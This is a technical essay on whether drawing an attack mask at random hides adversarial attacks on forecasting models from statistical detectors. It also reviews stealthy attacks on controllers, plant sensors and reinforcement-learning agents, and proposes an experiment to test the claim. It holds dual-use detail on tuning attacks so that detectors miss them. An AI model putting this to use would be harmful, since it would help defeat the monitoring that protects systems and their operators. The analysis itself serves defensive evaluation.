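When the attacker draws the mask at random, L is the average of the likelihood ratios for the individual masks, weighted by their probabilities. The square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, so the divergence for the random attack is at most the average of the divergences for the individual masks. This property, called convexity, also holds for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log L over attacked data. *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (Russo and Proutiere, 2021) uses it to bound how detectable a random attack can be.

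The comparison is only with the average mask. If one mask is much less visible than the others, an attacker who always uses it may be harder to detect than one who draws at random, though that mask may also do less damage.

Suppose that each of n series gives the defender one number, such as a standardised forecast error, and that on clean data these numbers are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The attacker adds a to one of them. If the defender knows that it is series i, the likelihood ratio is L_i = exp(ax_i − a²/2). The average of its square over clean data is exp(a²), so

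χ² = exp(a²) − 1.

If the attacker picks the series uniformly at random, the likelihood ratio is (L_1 + … + L_n)/n. Its square contains n squared terms, each with average exp(a²), and n(n − 1) cross terms, each with average 1 because the series are independent. Dividing the total by n² and subtracting 1 gives

χ² = (exp(a²) − 1)/n.

Choosing the attacked series at random divides the divergence by n. With nine series and a shift of 1, the divergence falls from 1.72 to 0.19. At a false alarm rate of 5%, a defender who knows which series is attacked catches 26% of attacks, while no test can catch more than 15% if the attacker chooses the series at random.

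The effect fades as the shift grows. In the table, the defender who doesn't know the series raises an alarm if the largest of the nine numbers exceeds 2.53, a threshold that also gives 5% false alarms. The attacker always shifts upwards.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Caught if the defender knows the series | Caught by the largest-of-nine test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 10% |
| 2 | 64% | 33% |
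| 3 | 91% | 69% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 99% |

If forecast errors have a standard deviation of a tenth of the largest reading, a change at Liu and colleagues' cap shifts a single hour's reading by 5 standard deviations. A defender could detect a shift that large almost as easily without knowing which hour was attacked.

The middle column also makes the random attack look better than it is, because a defender rarely knows in advance which series will be attacked. Over a single window of data, an attacker who picks one series at random and keeps it produces exactly the same distribution as one who picks a new series each time. The attack is hidden in that window because the defender doesn't know which series was picked. Randomness does help keep the choice hidden, since a defender has the forecasting model and can run the deterministic attack on it. For example, on Electricity with k = 1, a defender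 who guessed the target could have worked out that the deterministic attack picks series 5.

A random mask hides less when the attacker alters more series. Suppose the attacker shifts five of nine series by 1. A defender who knows which five can add up their values and catch 72% of attacks. If nine independent gates each select a series with probability ½, a defender who adds up all nine values still catches 45%, even though the gates alter only 4.5 series on average.

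### Repeated attacks

The best argument for random masks concerns repeated attacks. Suppose again that there are nine series, and the attacker shifts one of them by 1 in each of ten separate windows. If it is always the same series, the defender can add up each series' ten numbers and divide by √10, which brings the variance back to 1. The altered series then has a shift of √10, or about 3.2, and the largest-of-nine test detects the attack 75% of the time, even if the defender doesn't know beforehand which series will be altered.

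If the attacker draws a new series for each window, no single total builds up in this way. The ten windows are independent, so the average squared likelihood ratios multiply, and

χ² = (1 + (e − 1)/9)^10 − 1 ≈ 4.7.

By the bound above, no test with a 5% false alarm rate can detect this attack more than 53% of the time. More generally, for weak shifts, a defender needs about n times as many windows to gather the same evidence when the mask keeps changing as when it stays fixed at a known location.

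Liu and colleagues' attack gets less of this benefit because each mask applies to a whole history. Suppose the attacker raises every hourly reading of one series by half a standard deviation of its forecast error. If the hourly errors are independent, the defender can combine 96 of them, which makes the shift 0.5 × √96, or 4.9 standard deviations. The largest-of-nine test detects about 99% of such attacks from a single mask.

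Successive histories also overlap, since a model that forecasts every hour from 96 hours of history reuses 95 of those hours in the next forecast. If the attacker drew a new mask for each forecast, the reading for the same past hour would keep changing, and a defender could detect the attack just by comparing readings with a stored copy. An attacker could avoid this by altering each reading only once, as it arrives, but would then have to either keep the same mask for days or feed the model histories that mix several draws, which the sparse layer was never trained to produce.

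The deterministic attack may also target different series as conditions change, because it runs afresh on each history. Liu and colleagues don't report how often its targets change, so how much the two attacks differ in this respect is unknown.

### Tests that work just as well against random masks

Some tests don't depend on which series has changed, so drawing the mask at random can't weaken them. For example, a defender can add up the squares of the nine numbers and raise an alarm if the total is unusually high. At a 5% false alarm rate, this test detects a shift of 5 in any one series about 96% of the time. The largest-of-nine test is the same as putting a separate alarm on each series, with thresholds strict enough to keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%.

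In practice, forecast errors are correlated across series, which usually helps the defender. If two series have a correlation of 0.9, the defender can predict one from the other with an error whose standard deviation is 0.44 instead of 1. A shift of 1 in only one of them is then as noticeable as a shift of 2.3 would be without the correlation. Joint forecasters such as DeepVAR are designed to use these correlations, but independent gates don't take them into account when they select one series and leave out another that is closely correlated with it.

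A defender who knows the attack's distribution can also test for it directly. With independent series and independent gates, the likelihood ratio for the whole random attack is

L = Π_i (1 − r_i + r_i L_i),

where r_i is the inclusion probability of series i and L_i is the likelihood ratio if that series is under attack. This takes one short calculation per series, although there are 2ⁿ masks. By the Neyman–Pearson theorem, raising an alarm when L is large catches more attacks than any other test with the same false alarm rate. The defender still loses something by not knowing the mask, but the number of possible masks is no obstacle. In practice, the defender would have to estimate the r_i and the typical changes, perhaps by training a sparse layer on the same forecaster.

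Limiting only the average number of altered series lets some draws exceed the budget, and those draws are the easiest to detect. With the nine gates at ½ and shifts of 1, the test that sums all nine numbers catches 26% of draws that alter three series, 51% of those that alter five and 75% of those that alter seven. A quarter of draws exceed a budget of five, and their higher detection rate matters if a single alarm ends the attack.

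### Random attacks on control systems

Researchers studying attacks on automatic controllers have made detectability part of the attacker's objective and measured the result. Russo and Proutiere consider a system whose next state depends on both chance and the controller's action. The attacker secretly replaces that action. The defender sees the states and the intended actions, and wants to detect as soon as possible that the system has stopped responding normally.

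The standard test for this is CUSUM. It adds up the log-likelihood ratio at each step, resets the total to zero whenever it goes negative, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. If the defender accepts one false alarm every N steps on average and N is large, no test can have a worst-case expected delay much below ln(N)/I, where I is the average KL divergence per step. CUSUM reaches this limit. With one false alarm in 10,000 steps, the delay is about 16 steps if I is 0.56 and 44 if I is 0.21.

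Russo and Proutiere prove that the most harmful attack under a limit on divergence is in general random. This seems to support Liu and colleagues, but randomness helps here for a different reason. To make the problem solvable, Russo and Proutiere limit the average of the divergences of the separate actions, which ignores any reduction in divergence from mixing them. Randomness helps because it lets the attacker use up the limit exactly. If a harmful action has a divergence of 1 and the limit is 0.2, a deterministic attacker facing the same choice at every step can never use the action, whereas a random attacker can use it in a fifth of steps. An attacker with a limit on the average number of altered series gains in the same way. Because divergence is convex, the true divergence of the mixture may be lower than the average.

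The test used a simulated warehouse that must decide how much stock to order. It compared the random attack with two others: one that limits how far the attacker may move each order, and a deterministic one that is penalized for divergence. All three reduced the warehouse's performance by similar amounts. The random attack was the hardest to detect, taking roughly three times as long as the size-limited attack. That comparison mostly shows the value of training against divergence, since the size-limited attack wasn't trained to avoid it. The penalized deterministic attack is a closer control, but it could only produce a divergence of about 0.56 or none, while the random attack could target 0.21.

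A second result, from Russo and Proutiere, covers linear systems with Gaussian noise. They prove that if an attacker is rewarded for disturbing the system and penalized for divergence, the best Gaussian attack beats the best deterministic one whenever the weight on disturbance is small enough for a stable attack to exist. The reward is the squared size of the system's state, so random variation increases it directly. In the forecasting attack, however, such variation tends to weaken the attack.

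### Random changes to sensor readings

Attacks on sensors are closer to forecasting, because the attacker alters what the defender reads. *Optimal Construction of Data Injection Attacks on Process Systems* (Ye and Tang, 2025) studies an attacker who adds Gaussian noise to the readings of a chemical plant. The attacker maximises the disturbance to the plant while limiting the KL divergence between attacked and normal readings. If the weight on stealth is high enough, the best attack has a mean of zero.

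Their formula for the divergence also helps to assess the random magnitudes of the sparse layer. For one sensor with unit variance, a Gaussian change with mean μ and standard deviation σ gives a divergence of

½(μ² + σ² − ln(1 + σ²)).

A constant shift of 1 has a divergence of 0.50. Pure noise with σ = 1 has the same average squared size but a divergence of only 0.15. Adding the noise to the shift raises the divergence to 0.65, so random magnitudes make an attack harder to detect only if they replace a constant change rather than adding to it. The sparse layer has both a mean and a spread. An attacker who wants to double a forecast probably needs changes that consistently push in one direction, and the spread then makes those changes easier to detect.

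Ye and Tang simulated two reactors in series, with a concentration and a temperature sensor on each. They chose k sensors one at a time, always adding the one that most improved the attacker's objective, and applied the likelihood-ratio test to the readings. As k rose from 1 to 4, the detection probability increased roughly linearly while the false alarm rate stayed about the same. The disturbance to the plant also grew roughly in proportion. This supports the assumption behind sparse attacks that altering fewer inputs makes an attack harder to detect.

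It provides no direct evidence about random masks, since the selected sensors stay the same and the likelihood-ratio test uses the attack's exact distribution. But if detection probability is linear in the number of altered sensors, as the straight line suggests, an attacker with an average budget of k who sometimes alters more than k sensors and sometimes fewer has the same average chance of detection as one who always alters k. Four sensors cover only a short range, however, and the line must flatten before the probability reaches 1.

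Attacking either sensor on the first reactor disturbed the plant more than attacking one on the second, and was easier to detect. An attacker who chose sensors at random would sometimes choose one on the first reactor.

### Attacks on what an agent observes

*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) studies software agents trained by reinforcement learning to act on observations, for example to balance a pole on a moving cart. The attacker feeds the agent false observations and is trained to reduce the agent's reward while limiting the KL divergence between the distributions of what the agent sees over a whole episode with and without the attack.

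The paper's simplest example shows how randomness can make an attack undetectable. A system starts in state A with probability 1/3 and in state B with probability 2/3, and the agent must respond to the state it sees. An attacker who always reports the wrong state makes A appear in 2/3 of episodes, which a patient defender would notice. If the attacker instead always reports B when the state is A, but reports A only half the time when the state is B, the agent sees A in 1/3 of episodes, the same as without an attack. The agent's expected reward still falls from 1 to 1/6.

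This works because the attacker bases each lie on the true state and sets its probability to restore the usual frequencies. A change drawn without regard to the data can't do this. For example, adding an independent random amount to a normally distributed series always changes its distribution, unless the amount is zero. The sparse layer's gates don't depend on the history, although its magnitudes can, and its training doesn't reward attacks for restoring the usual frequencies.

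Franzmeyer and colleagues then attacked agents in four standard simulations. The defender used a detector trained on normal episodes, with a CUSUM rule that raised false alarms 3% of the time. The detector caught two existing kinds of attack in nearly every episode but rarely caught the attacks with limited divergence, although all of them had the same cap on the size of each change. When Franzmeyer and colleagues counted a detected attack as a failure, the existing attacks did almost no damage.

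A limit on divergence explains this result better than randomness. Under a bound that Franzmeyer and colleagues cite, a test with a 3% false-alarm rate can catch at most 17% of attacks if the divergence over a whole episode is, for example, 0.1. They also adjusted the limit to the detector's sensitivity in each simulation, so a better detector might have caught more. Liu and colleagues' sparse layer has no such limit, so it is more like the attacks that the detector caught.

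Ten people also watched videos of two of the simulations. They recognised the existing attacks with high accuracy, but marked the attacks with limited divergence as suspicious about as often as normal episodes. With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate difference. Still, it suggests that an attack can look normal to people even when individual changes are large, if the observations still seem to follow the laws of motion. A sparse attack on electricity data might also look normal if the altered series kept their daily pattern, but Liu and colleagues' loss doesn't require this.

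### How to test the claim

A fair test would separate the effect of drawing the mask at random from the effects of secrecy, of magnitude and of a varying number of altered series. Five versions of the attack would be enough:

| Attack | How the attacker chooses the series |
|---|---|
| Fixed | The same k series in every window |
| Recomputed | The deterministic attack, run again for each window |
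| Random but kept | One random mask of exactly k series, used in every window |
| Redrawn | A new random mask of exactly k series for each window |
| Independent gates | A new mask for each window, with k series on average |

Any given series should be equally likely to be selected under the kept mask, the redrawn masks and the independent gates. Comparing the kept and redrawn masks then shows how much changing the mask reduces detection, and comparing the redrawn masks with the independent gates shows how much detection increases when the number of attacked series can vary. The researchers would repeat the test with many different kept masks, since changes to some series are easier to notice than changes to others. All five attacks need to use the same clipping and leave the target's own history unchanged.

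Comparing attacks matched only on k would be misleading, because a stronger attack may need smaller changes. The researchers should scale the changes until every attack does the same average damage to the forecast, then compare detection rates. They should repeat this at several levels of damage and with several caps on the size of the changes, from a few per cent of a series' own typical value to half the overall maximum, which Liu and colleagues allow.

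The defender needs a range of tests: one for each series, one on total energy, one that predicts each series from the others, one that adds up evidence on each series over time, and the likelihood-ratio test for a defender who knows the distribution of masks. For each test, the researchers would set the threshold on separate clean data and report the detection rate after one, ten and a hundred windows, and the delay before the first alarm. If the calculations above are a good guide, redrawing the mask will help the attacker mainly against the test that adds up evidence on each series, and only when the changes are small. It should make no difference to the energy test after one window.

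The published datasets are just large enough to compare detection rates. Electricity has 5,790 hourly steps, which make only 60 separate windows of 96 hours. With 60 windows, a detection rate of 50% has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. But the 370 customers form 37 groups of ten, each with its own forecaster, which raises the total to about 2,200 windows before any are set aside for training. With 1,000 windows for each attack, the difference between detection rates of 70% and 75% would be about 2.5 standard errors, or somewhat less if the groups' errors are correlated.
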